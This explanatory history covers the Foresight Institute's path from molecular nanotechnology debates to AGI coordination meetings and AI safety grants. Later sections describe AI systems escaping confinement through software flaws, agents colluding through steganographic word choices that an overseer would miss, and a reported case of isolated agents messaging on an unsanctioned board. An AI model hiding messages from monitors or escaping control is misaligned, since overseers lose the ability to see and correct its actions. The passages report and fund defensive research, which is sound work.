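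Smalley gave two reasons. Several atoms take part in a chemical reaction at once, and he assumed that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit around a reaction site about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it, so the assembler could not reliably release it in the right place.

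Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with Smalley's answer and one more letter from each of them. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

In the open letter, Drexler denied that he had ever proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules and let them undergo ordinary chemical reactions. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, the cell's machines for making proteins, already work without fingers.

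Smalley took this as a concession that fingers would not work, and turned to enzymes. He asked where a robot would get them, how it would choose the right one and how it would replace a damaged one. He also argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that depended on them could make something like wood or flesh, but not steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He said chemists had not found equally precise chemistry without water in centuries of work, and asked Drexler to describe it if that was what he had in mind.

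Drexler answered that the model was a factory. Conveyors would carry molecules to machines that pressed them together in the right position, without solvent or enzymes. A molecule's atoms are already bonded to one another, so they need no separate support while it reacts. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would also prevent most unwanted reactions. He calculated that, with suitable molecules, such a machine could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches between zero and one. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, and asked for an independent scientific review.

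Smalley was not satisfied. He compared pushing two molecules together to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He said the molecules would react, but usually in the wrong way, because the atoms have to move along a particular path that a robot arm cannot control. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably. To control the others, the arm would need something like an enzyme at its tip, which would again require a liquid. He ended by accusing Drexler and his allies of frightening children with a monster that could not exist.

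Smalley's fat fingers objection doesn't apply to Drexler's proposal, which didn't need a finger for each atom. Smalley also exaggerated the need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing very little of it. His doubt about the number of usable reactions is much stronger, because Drexler would need a large set of reliable reactions to build complicated machines, and he had calculations but no working system. In 1999, Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a microscope to join a carbon monoxide molecule to a single iron atom. Their experiment showed that a machine can form a chosen bond by positioning the parts, but it is little evidence that a machine could do so a million times a second with many kinds of molecule.

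The two men also disagreed about what the public should hear. Smalley thought talk of disaster threatened support for research, while Drexler thought the danger of abuse was a reason for the United States and its allies to develop the technology first. He compared failing to do so to unilateral disarmament. *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge* (2003), the institute's announcement of the exchange, said in its headline that Smalley had failed to defend national policy. The New Atlantis (2004) also judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. But Drexler was asking for a large engineering programme, and a funder could reasonably want more than a proposal nobody had refuted.

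### What the government paid for

President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme, in January 2000. Much of the research it supported was nanotechnology as Smalley and many other scientists used the word. MIT Technology Review described their conviction that controlling the structure of materials down to a few atoms would transform fields from computing to medicine. These scientists wanted better materials, sensors and electronic components, and most did not need an assembler.

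The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed on 3 December 2003, gave the programme a basis in law. The Act defined nanotechnology broadly enough to include Drexler's proposal, but it did not set up a programme to build assemblers. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) described national policy as excluding molecular assembly. The New Atlantis claimed, however, that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, while the industry's representatives had far more modest products to offer, such as stain-resistant trousers.

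The Act did require the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as they do when a soap film forms. Drexler regarded it as a useful first step, but his proposal depended on machines that put molecules in place. Congress also asked the Council whether responsible development required standards or guidelines, and listed subjects to consider, including self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption and defensive technologies. The list is very close to the contents of the Foresight Guidelines, and the request was probably the closest their subject came to official policy.

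The Council published its review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. The reviewers did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and they accepted that people could calculate how such systems might perform. But they concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that engineers would eventually achieve, or say which line of research would lead there. They recommended funding research that produced experimental demonstrations and connected them to the theory. They also called for more research into nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment.

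This was a fair answer to Smalley, who had claimed to know that assemblers could not work. It also gave officials little reason to write rules for replicators. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* found broad consensus forming on only one matter of nanotechnology policy, the need to study the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles for possible regulation.

### Factories without replicators

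Drexler had told Smalley that his factories would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix set out the safety argument in the paper *Safe exponential manufacturing*. Merkle had argued in 1989 that a factory replicator would not need the machinery for living in the wild. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a manufacturer does not need a free-standing replicator at all. It can give each task to a separate device fixed in place, supply the molecules and power from outside, and keep the instructions in an ordinary computer.

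One version of the idea uses what Merkle called convergent assembly. The smallest devices make tiny blocks, larger devices join these into bigger blocks, and so on until the product is large enough to hold. No device in the chain can make another like itself.

The whole factory can still make a second factory if somebody orders it to. If this took a day and every new factory joined the work, there would be about a billion factories after 30 days. Production can therefore grow as explosively as Drexler had promised in 1986, but only while people keep supplying each factory with prepared molecules and electricity.

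Lewis's *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (2009) traces the realisation that runaway accidents were a "red herring" to an article Drexler published in 1988. Lewis adds that by the 1990s it was apparent that general-purpose assemblers would be an extremely inefficient way to manufacture anything. After Joy's essay, people making this argument had a much larger audience to convince.

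The argument deals well with the accident that the guidelines were mainly written to prevent. A broken conveyor does not become a free-living replicator, and a manufacturer who never builds such a replicator cannot accidentally release one. The argument deals much less well with misuse, since a factory that builds to atomic precision would be well suited to making a dangerous replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler warned that new weapons, sudden shifts of economic and political power, and environmental damage from large-scale production would all need careful policy.

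The central rule against replication in nature was therefore easy to obey and not very useful. Manufacturers had no reason to break it, and it did not apply to most of what Phoenix and Drexler now feared.

### A nanotechnology institute

The Foresight Institute stayed in the field. In 2005 it renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute, a name it kept until 2009. The new name tied it more closely to nanotechnology at a time when most people used that word for something other than what the institute's founders had proposed.

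In July 2005 the Foresight Institute joined the American group that advises the nanotechnology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). David Forrest represented it there. The work covered terminology, measurement, health and safety, and the specification of materials. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* describes how Forrest tried to keep Drexler's subject part of the discussion. He directed the committee's experts to the definition of "nanosystems" in Drexler's 1992 book and objected when they changed the meaning of "top down" and "bottom up", terms that the institute says it first applied to nanotechnology in 1989. He also edited the Wikipedia article on them. After three years the committee still had no ratified definition of nanotechnology. Forrest called the process "glacial", but thought that a seat on the committee preserved the institute's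 standing in education and policy.

*Productive Nanosystems*, the 2007 roadmap with Battelle, dealt with the engineering and described how researchers might get from existing methods to machines that build with atomic precision. Two years later, Lewis saw progress along one of its routes in DNA structures and newly designed proteins. The roadmap was a sensible reply to the National Research Council, which had asked for experiments, and to Smalley, who had asked how any of this would work. In 2000 the institute had tried to convince people that it could manage the dangers of assemblers, but now it had to convince them that the technology deserved any attention.

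### Rules that nobody was waiting for

There is no good evidence that any company, grant-making body or government agency ever adopted the guidelines. Lewis, who reviewed them in 2009, names no adopter, and the institute does not mention them in its account of its work on standards. Jim Von Ehr of Zyvex had publicly supported them, but public support is weaker than a company certifying its compliance or a funder requiring compliance from its grantees. Some companies may have followed the guidelines without saying so, which would have been easy for a maker of coatings or carbon nanotubes because it had no replicators to control.

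In a paper prepared for a July 2009 workshop in the virtual world *Second Life*, Lewis explained why there was so little demand by returning to the comparison with Asilomar. The geneticists of 1975 had experiments on hold until safety rules were set. Self-replicating nanotechnology was still a proposal that most scientists doubted, and Lewis thought it was decades away. He wrote that none of the work needed in the next decade or so was "awaiting guidelines" on how to stop such machines from escaping.

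He thought the better parallel with Asilomar was the debate about nanomaterials, which companies were already selling and some studies had linked to health and environmental risks. He expected no serious discussion of replicators until most people agreed that the technology was at least very likely to arrive soon. This is a criticism of the guidelines' timing more than their content. The guidelines might still be useful if somebody came close to building an assembler, but by then the builders would have real designs to examine and would probably want more specific rules.

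Lewis also thought the guidelines focused on the wrong part of the machine. People might one day want self-replicating systems to consume whatever lay around them, for example to clear rubble after a disaster or to turn an asteroid into a place to live. Such a system would do much of what gray goo would do, but under control. Its safety would depend less on restrictions built into the copying machinery than on "the behavior of the intelligence controlling the systems".

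## When did AI enter the institute's work?

Others at the Foresight Institute had thought before Lewis did that the intelligence controlling the machines might matter more than the machines themselves. The institute's founders included AI in their picture of the future from the start, before any disappointment with nanotechnology, although the institute held no regular meetings on AI safety until 2017.

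### Thinking machines in 1986

Drexler gave AI its own chapter in *Engines of Creation*. He distinguished technical AI, which would solve engineering problems, from social AI, which would deal with people. He thought technical AI would change the world whether or not anyone achieved social AI, because a machine can design a factory without passing for a human. One of his examples was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It had helped Lenat design a fleet that won a national tournament in a space-battle game.

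Drexler expected AI and assemblers to speed up each other's development. Engineers would need automated help to design machines with billions of parts, and assemblers could build very small, fast computers. He compared the speed of nerve cells with that of electronic switches and estimated that a brain-like electronic machine could think roughly a million times faster than a person, doing a year's thinking in 32 seconds. The estimate covers only speed, and in 1986 nobody knew how to make such a machine think.

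Drexler also named thinking machines, along with replicators, as a basic threat to people and to life on Earth. Even a brutal government needs people to work and fight for it, but one of his worst fears was that a government with assemblers and advanced AI could discard them.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the book's foreword. He compared the possible effect of AI on human thought with the effects of language and writing. Minsky later chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler recalled that he and Minsky had discussed AI safety around 1990 and that Minsky had told him to write the ideas up. Drexler had only just done so, after what he called "decades of procrastination". He was recalling conversations from nearly thirty years earlier and did not say what they had concluded, but the book makes his account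 easy to believe.

In the same talk, Drexler said that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that the reverse was now true. He was describing what people could discuss without losing their audience. AI research slumped in the late 1980s, after companies found that commercial systems did much less than their makers had promised. Meanwhile, IBM and DuPont sent people to the institute's first nanotechnology conference. Drexler's remark exaggerates how welcome nanotechnology was, since many scientists avoided it for fear of being associated with gray goo. But it suggests that a lack of AI on the institute's programmes in the 1990s is weak evidence about what its members were thinking.

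### What happened in 1997?

The institute has claimed that in 1997 it hosted the first serious discussion of AGI. At least two of its events that year might support the claim.

In May 1997 the institute held a weekend gathering in a Palo Alto hotel for its Senior Associates, members who had pledged at least $250 a year for five years. Minsky, by then an adviser to the institute, had an hour late on Saturday afternoon for a talk and discussion. Peterson (1997), in *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering*, told members that his topic was impossible to predict but that he would probably at least touch on nanotechnology. The other sessions covered subjects including new nanotechnology companies, life extension and "technolibertarianism", and none had AI in its title. Minsky may have led a serious discussion of AGI, but the meeting was off the record and the programme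 does not list one.

Better evidence comes from the institute's fifth conference on molecular nanotechnology, held that November. Mark Gubrud's conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, contains the earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" known to historians of the term. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, meant systems that could rival or surpass the human brain and do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence.

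He argued that such systems could make war between major powers more likely. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate because neither side could expect to gain by attacking. But a country with self-replicating factories, or with weapons factories run entirely by AI, could double its arsenal repeatedly at little cost. If two rivals doubled their forces every month, the one that started two months late would have only a quarter as many weapons. Each would therefore feel pressure to start first, and once both had large forces close together, the first to strike would have an advantage.

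Gubrud expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed about five years away, and he doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he called for arms control, inspections and eventually an integrated international security system. He thought these measures would probably collapse if countries kept threatening each other with force.

This is a serious argument about the dangers of AGI, but Gubrud wrote mostly about assemblers and treated AI as a second route to the same military instability. It is also unclear how much he discussed it with others. The full paper's heading calls it a draft for a talk, but the abstract calls it a poster, which authors usually explain to whoever stops to look.

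The word "first" is much harder to defend. Minsky had signed the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave AI its name. In a passage quoted by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the proposal conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Two years later, according to Open Philanthropy (2016), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon claimed that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

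Others had already discussed the dangers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge warned a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that superhuman intelligence might end the human era. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, a year before Gubrud's paper.

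The institute can reasonably claim that the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" was at one of its conferences. Its staff seem to have forgotten this by the time *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a post on the institute's website about twelve years later, credited the term to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

### Which technology should come first?

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In the early 2000s, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence, an intellect far better than any human one in nearly every field, should be developed before advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom set out the argument in his 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A friendly superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to help them control a superintelligence.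 If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the dangers of both.

Suppose that nanotechnology has a probability *n* of causing a catastrophe if people face it alone, and that superintelligence has a probability *s*. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is

(1 − *n*)(1 − *s*).

If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − *s*. For illustration, if the risk from nanotechnology (*n*) is 10% and the risk from superintelligence (*s*) is 20%, that chance is 80%, compared with 72% if humanity has to face both risks.

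All else being equal, superintelligence should come first. But a project that hurries to beat nanotechnology may take less care. If haste raised *s* from 20% to 30%, the chance of survival would fall to 70%, which is worse than letting nanotechnology arrive first. In this example, the argument fails once *s* exceeds 28%. Bostrom recognised this problem and wanted people to build superintelligence as soon as possible but with great care, which a race may make impossible.

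Assemblers could also make AI more dangerous, because they might produce computers so cheap and powerful that somebody could build a superintelligence by brute force, without understanding it well. This strengthens the case against letting nanotechnology come first. On the other hand, a world that had learned to inspect and control assemblers might be better at controlling AI, in which case *s* would be lower when AI arrived.

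Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, posted about twenty years after the institute's first conference, said that people at its meetings had debated since that conference whether AI or nanotechnology would come first. The writer guessed that real AI was about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade beyond that. The date for AI was too early, but the order looks right so far, since AI has advanced a great deal and nobody has built an assembler. Some people compared powerful technology to giving children loaded guns, and the writer replied that AI, if built well, would be more like giving the children an adult.

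The comparison is attractive but imperfect, because children do not have to design the adult who looks after them. The post mentioned that humanity might make weapons from AI as well, but said little about how to make the adult trustworthy.

The institute had also begun to sponsor work on AGI. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who had written books on nanotechnology and AI, became its president in 2009. That year the institute supported the AGI Roadmap, for which Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised a meeting at the University of Tennessee. The participants wanted to agree on milestones for AGI, much as the institute had done for nanotechnology in its roadmap with Battelle.

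One proposal was the Wozniak Test, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot would have to enter a house it had never seen, find the kitchen and the equipment, and make coffee to the householder's taste. Engineers could program each step for a single kitchen, but houses and coffee makers vary so much that the robot would have to learn, and to find out for itself which problems it needed to solve.

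In January 2010 the institute held a conference in Palo Alto on the synergy of molecular manufacturing and AGI. The conference combined the same two technologies as Drexler's 1986 chapter, and by then the institute was promoting both. There is little sign that it had a separate AI safety programme. It treated AGI much as it treated nanotechnology, as a great ambition that researchers had neglected in favour of easier work.

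### Three meetings on AGI

By early 2017, interest in AI had grown far beyond the Foresight Institute. In recordings the institute published that January, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson complained that AI had "sucked all the air out of the room". Julia Bossmann, then the institute's president, said part of its mission was to connect the engineers making breakthroughs with the public who would live with the results. The panel discussed whether safety should come first.

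On 10 August 2017, the institute brought 22 people to San Francisco because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. The group included staff from OpenAI, Google Brain and organisations that studied AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Allison Duettmann (2017) wrote up their conclusions in *Artificial General Intelligence: Timeframes & Policy*. She had studied AI safety as part of a master's degree in philosophy and public policy, according to the Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*.

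Participants' estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from zero to eighty years. The zero came from participants who counted civilisation as a whole as a superintelligence, or who thought that a primitive AGI already existed. Many gave a substantial probability to AGI within 25 years, and the group took seriously the chance that it would arrive in five to ten. They did not much trust these figures, because researchers who talk mainly to one another may count the same opinion several times. Predicting that AGI is inevitable may also discourage people from trying to influence when it arrives.

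The participants therefore looked for safety measures that would help whether AGI came soon or late, but some of their proposals conflicted. One argument for hurrying was that a later AGI would run on more powerful hardware and might improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene. Another was that the world remains in danger for as long as any reckless group might build an AGI first. A careful group could end that period by building a limited system able to prevent a hostile takeover, though switching it on would also be dangerous.

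Drexler made the argument for delay. He proposed that developers build many separate AI services, each with a limited task, and use some of them to improve others. Together, the services could be as capable as an AGI without any single agent pursuing its own goals. In his 2018 talk, Drexler gave the example of a system that knows a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives but only translates text. The proposal has much in common with the technical AI of *Engines of Creation*. But Duettmann noted that developers might still see a collection of services as second best and build the AGI anyway.

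The participants also failed to agree on whether a multipolar world, with several powers working towards AGI at once, would be safer than one with a single leader. Several powers could check one another, but each might neglect safety to get there first. A single leader would be freer to slow down, but it might abuse its power or provoke its rivals to attack.

One of their ideas for cooperation was for governments to sort AI systems into green, yellow and red levels and forbid the red ones, which would include systems that rewrite themselves. This would be easier to enforce for hardware than for software. Another idea was to use smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. If a country would gain ten units of advantage by secretly breaking a treaty, but a contract would then publish secrets worth fifteen, cheating would leave the country five units worse off.

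The difficulty is that the contract has to reliably detect cheating by the country. If a hacker or a programming error triggered the penalty, an honest country would lose its secrets. Duettmann compared the danger to the Cold War idea of a doomsday device, which would retaliate automatically.

A year later the institute invited people to discuss how to prevent a race to AGI. In its survey, 72% of respondents had voted for a meeting on coordination, especially between great powers. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers* (2018), Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended that rivals start by cooperating on practical problems where little was at stake. Success there would give them habits and institutions to use when the stakes were higher. They also wanted a lasting network of experts who trusted each other and could act quickly in a crisis.

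These aims are sensible, but the report's call for changes to immigration law to attract talented researchers fits them badly, because such changes help one country compete with another for the same people. The report also acknowledged that its authors mostly had Western backgrounds. It said that a definition of good AI in terms of human rights might not suit the Chinese government, and suggested looking for common ground that did not depend on individual rights.

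On 20 June 2019 the participants tried to develop coordination projects, and *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) describes a wide range of them. Brian Tse, of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, proposed an initiative to connect Chinese AI developers with foreign ones, arguing that companies and researchers could keep talking even when their governments had fallen out. Jeffrey Ladish led a session on nuclear war. AI might reduce the risk by making false alarms about missile launches less common, or increase it by speeding up weapons and leaving leaders less time to think.

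Pindar Wong of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative suggested a way to detect a sudden breakthrough. Chips would keep a mathematical record of the training they did and earn digital tokens for it. If one developer suddenly produced far more tokens than the others, everyone would know it might be pulling ahead, and they could call for a pause. The scheme would work only for developers who used such chips and reported honestly, and anyone planning a secret project would have a strong reason to train on other hardware.

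Another session dealt with publication. Earlier that year OpenAI had held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce spam and false news. Peter Eckersley and Rosie Campbell of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, discussed having researchers describe the risks of their work when they applied for grants or submitted papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors for such a statement, but other people had made similar proposals and the meeting may not have influenced the decision.

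| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How soon might AGI arrive, and how should governments prepare? | How can great powers and companies avoid a race? | Which projects would help rivals cooperate? |
| Named participants | 22 | 51 | 53 |
| Main recommendations | Fund AI safety; take cyberattacks and autonomous weapons seriously | Begin with low-stakes problems; build a trusted network of experts | Connect Chinese and foreign developers; assess research risks before publication |

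The meetings considered how to advance AI as well as how to restrain it. In 2019 Tom Kalil, a former White House science official, led a session on investing in the data, hardware and tests that AI researchers need. Duettmann and colleagues reported a finding that many advances came 18 years after the paper that introduced the method but only three years after a suitable dataset became available. If that is right, building new datasets could bring useful applications much sooner but could also leave less time for safety research.

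It is difficult to judge what the three meetings achieved, because their organisers cared more about getting people from different groups to know and trust one another than about agreeing on a policy, and trust is hard to measure. Foresight Institute's *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* (2018) says participants rated the meetings "one of the top events on AI Safety in the world", but it was a fundraising letter, so the institute had good reason to choose the most flattering comment.

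In the same letter, the institute asked for about $30,000 for the AI meetings, out of a total of up to $190,000, and announced more workshops on molecular machines. At one workshop in 2018, Goertzel and the chemist Chris Schafmeister had planned to use AI to design nanoscale structures, one of the uses Drexler had foreseen. Peterson and the security researcher Mark Miller, who had both helped to draft the nanotechnology guidelines in Monterey, attended all three AGI meetings while continuing their work on nanotechnology.

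### From governance to security

The institute had chosen coordination partly because it considered the subject neglected, but by the 2018 meeting it was becoming less so. The Future of Humanity Institute had started a programme on AI governance, OpenAI had issued a charter, Google had announced its AI principles, and the British parliament had set up a committee on AI. Duettmann and colleagues listed these efforts as a reason for the groups to meet and compare progress. But with so many others working on governance, another annual meeting on it had less to add.

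The institute began bringing AI safety researchers together with experts in computer security and cryptography, the use of codes to protect and verify information. It held workshops on these subjects in 2022 and 2023. It believed that few people worked across these fields and that its own community, which already included many security researchers and programmers, could contribute.

After the 2017 meeting, participants had already named coordination between great powers, cybersecurity and the ways AGI might first emerge as especially useful topics for the future. The institute took up coordination over the next two years and then moved to security. Alan Karp had also spoken at the 2019 meeting about the poor state of the world's computer systems.

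Duettmann had set out the reasons in 2017. Even if researchers learned to give an AGI exactly the right goals, they could not rely on it to pursue them while it ran on insecure computers. An attacker might break in and change its instructions, or a bug might distort them. A confined AGI might use a software flaw to escape or rewrite itself. Such a failure might be a nuisance in a narrow program, but with an AGI, developers might not be able to recover and try again.

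She argued that programmers had known how to prevent many such attacks since the 1960s and 1970s. One method was to let each program use only the resources it had been explicitly given. A modern example of secure software was seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers had mathematically proved important facts about its security, and it had withstood a serious test attack. The main obstacle was cost, because companies had built an economy worth trillions of dollars on insecure software and few wanted to start again.

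Unlike much other work on AGI, security is useful even if AGI never arrives, because hospitals and electricity grids need protection from ordinary hackers. A perfectly secure computer will still run an AI with harmful goals, though, so security can support the effort to give AI the right goals but cannot replace it.

Some participants in 2017 doubted that stronger security would always make the world safer. They argued that a country able to stop a rival's AI project with a cyberattack might not need to bomb it. Others replied that such an attack could also destabilise the world, and the group did not settle the matter. The first argument depends on the victim not retaliating in some other way.

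In 2023 the institute also held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 technical roadmap for emulation, chaired the workshop, and participants considered whether emulation could make AI safer. In August of that year the institute also began giving grants for AI safety research. The security series continued with a workshop on multipolar scenarios in May 2024. By then expected timelines for AGI had shortened again, and the institute had been considering whether to revive the meetings on coordination.

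## What AI safety work does the institute support?

The Foresight Institute launched its AI safety grants in August 2023 and chose their subjects from its own meetings. Applicants could propose work on computer security and cryptography, safe relations among many AI systems, or neurotechnology, which covers tools for recording, modelling and connecting to brains. In 2025 the institute added a fourth area, the use of AI to automate research and forecasting. It does not fund general research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because many other funders already do and it wanted to support approaches they neglected.

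### Announced budgets and awarded grants

At the launch, the Foresight Institute expected to give out between $1 million and $1.2 million a year. It later sought more money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. By then it had awarded $440,000 to ten projects, often giving applicants only the lowest amount they asked for. It had also found twelve more applications that it thought worth supporting but could not afford, which requested between $890,000 and $3.1 million in total. Because it was seeking donations, the institute had a reason to stress how much more it could spend, but this concern applies less to the $440,000 it had already awarded.

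The announced budget then grew about fourfold. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) gives an annual range of $4.5 million to $5.5 million. In its June 2025 newsletter, *New $5M RFPs, Tickets for Vision Weekend & Grants Deadline*, the institute wrote, "We give out $5M in grants each year". It also said it was moving away from general applications and would request specific work in 39 areas.

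In its *Secure AI Grant*, the Foresight Institute advertised the same annual budget that autumn but warned applicants that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the current round. The $5 million may therefore not be the amount it paid out in 2025, which only its accounts can establish.

| | Announced annual budget | Subjects | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
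| Launch, 2023 | $1–1.2 million | Three AI safety areas | $44,000 on average for the first ten |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | Four AI safety areas | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| Mid-2026 | About $3 million | Seven areas, including longevity and molecular nanotechnology | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | No annual figure | Three calls on computing power, coordination and science | $30,000 to $100,000 |

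The fall from $5 million to $3 million understates the drop in safety grants, because the later figure covers more subjects. Applicants in longevity and molecular nanotechnology did not have to meet the AI safety criteria, according to Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. An equal split of the $3 million among the seven areas would give the other five about $2.1 million, less than half of the 2025 budget. Their actual share was probably higher, since the institute gave larger grants for safety than for longevity or nanotechnology. The institute also began to offer free offices and computing power, which the grant figures may not include.

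### Security for AI systems

The case for this area, like Duettmann's in 2017, starts with the fact that AI runs on insecure computers. AI now also speeds up attacks on them. In *Security technologies for securing AI systems*, the Foresight Institute argues that people who patch one vulnerability at a time cannot keep up, and it wants AI to do much of the defending.

In automated red-teaming, an AI attacks a system on behalf of its owner and reports the weaknesses. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification says. If the specification is right, a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, while testing covers only the attacks somebody tried. Experts take a long time to write such proofs, so the institute hopes AI can help. It also supports cryptography that lets people check a claim without seeing the secret information behind it. For example, a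 company could prove that its model had passed an agreed test without handing over the model.

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, received a grant to define exactly what an attacker of an AI system can and cannot do. One of their subjects was watermarks, hidden patterns that mark a text or picture as the work of AI. A designer's claim that nobody can remove a watermark means little unless the designer says whether the attacker can use the program that detects it. The researchers expected to break many existing schemes whose designers had not defined the attacker's abilities. In its later *Request for Proposals*, the institute credits the project with identifying overlooked vulnerabilities but does not list them.

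Another grant supported the partnership between OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy technology, and the British government's AI Safety Institute. The two had agreed to install systems that would let researchers study AI across companies, research organisations and government. With suitable technology, a government could test a company's model with questions about biological weapons without seeing the model itself or revealing the questions to the company. A third project used hacking exercises to measure how well language models could break into computers, to estimate what criminals might do with them and to learn whether a model could escape human control by hacking the servers it runs on.

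A tool that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The institute's answer is to automate the whole defence, so that AI finds a flaw, repairs it and proves that the repair works before an attacker can exploit the flaw. This is convincing for a company that can update its software in a day, but much less so for a hospital that runs old equipment for years after the manufacturer has stopped repairing it.

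### Cooperation among many AI systems

AI systems that are safe individually may not be safe together. For example, if competing shops let AI agents set their prices, the agents might learn to keep prices high by not undercutting each other, even though no shopkeeper told them to collude. Foresight Institute's *Safe multi-agent scenarios* lists deception, collusion and concentration of power among the possible results of such interactions. The institute wants researchers to design both the agents and the rules and institutions that govern how agents deal with each other and with people.

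Some of the AI agents the institute hopes to see would look for agreements that leave nobody worse off. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from another research organisation, Forethought, explains why AI might be good at this. Both sides could trust a secure AI with information they would not show each other. For example, two companies might each tell it privately what they would need to delay a dangerous project, and it would reveal only whether their conditions were compatible. Today neither company may want to speak first, in case the other uses the information against it.

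One grantee set out to test whether AI agents could collude by steganography, hiding a message inside something innocent. An agent might write "big" to signal a one and "large" to signal a zero, and an overseer reading the text would notice nothing odd. The project would also examine how models exploit weaknesses in a negotiation. Another grant paid for work on the software behind Intelligence Rising, a workshop in which officials and executives play through possible futures of AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed the workshop, and demand for it was growing. The workshop trains people to cooperate, and its effect on AI systems is at best indirect.

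In its autumn 2026 call for proposals, *II. Coordination and accountability*, the institute concedes that systems that make cooperation easier can also make collusion and manipulation easier. It argues that the structures through which agents cooperate are the natural place to put safeguards, such as having agents check each other's work. But such safeguards can monitor only the messages that pass through them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board during an attack on the company Hugging Face. The steganography project is valuable because it tests whether agents will go around the official channel.

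The institute also wants to build on an idea from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It is very hard to combine the wishes of many people and machines into one goal that suits them all. They might find it easier to agree on which boundaries to respect, such as those protecting the contents of a private computer or the affairs of a community. Each would then have something safe to fall back on if an agreement failed. However, people already disagree about where such boundaries lie, and a very capable AI could harm someone without crossing an agreed boundary.

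### Neurotechnology and whole brain emulation

The institute's 2023 workshop on whole brain emulation had considered whether emulation could make AI safer, and the grants let the institute fund research on the question. An emulated human brain would be a software mind with human values, because it would copy the brain that holds them. If such minds existed when AGI arrived, people would have allies that could think at the speed of computers.

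Other projects in this area do not need a complete emulation. Brain-computer interfaces might let people supervise AI more quickly and with better understanding. Researchers might also train AI models to match recordings of brain activity, in the hope that the models would reason more like humans. Cheaper "lo-fi" emulations would skip the brain's fine structure and learn from behaviour. The Foresight Institute's example is a model trained on video of an animal's whole life. This would require much less scanning, but it weakens the argument for trusting the result, because a model that imitates an animal in every recorded situation may still behave differently in a new one.

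The worm *C. elegans* shows how much work the full approach involves. It has only 302 nerve cells, and scientists published a map of their connections in 1986. But such a map does not show how strongly each cell responds to the signals it receives. The Foresight Institute gave seed funding to a project that aims to control and measure the responses of every one of these cells. Other grantees are developing silicon particles that would let microscopes see deeper into living brains, and an X-ray method that could make scanning a brain's wiring much faster.

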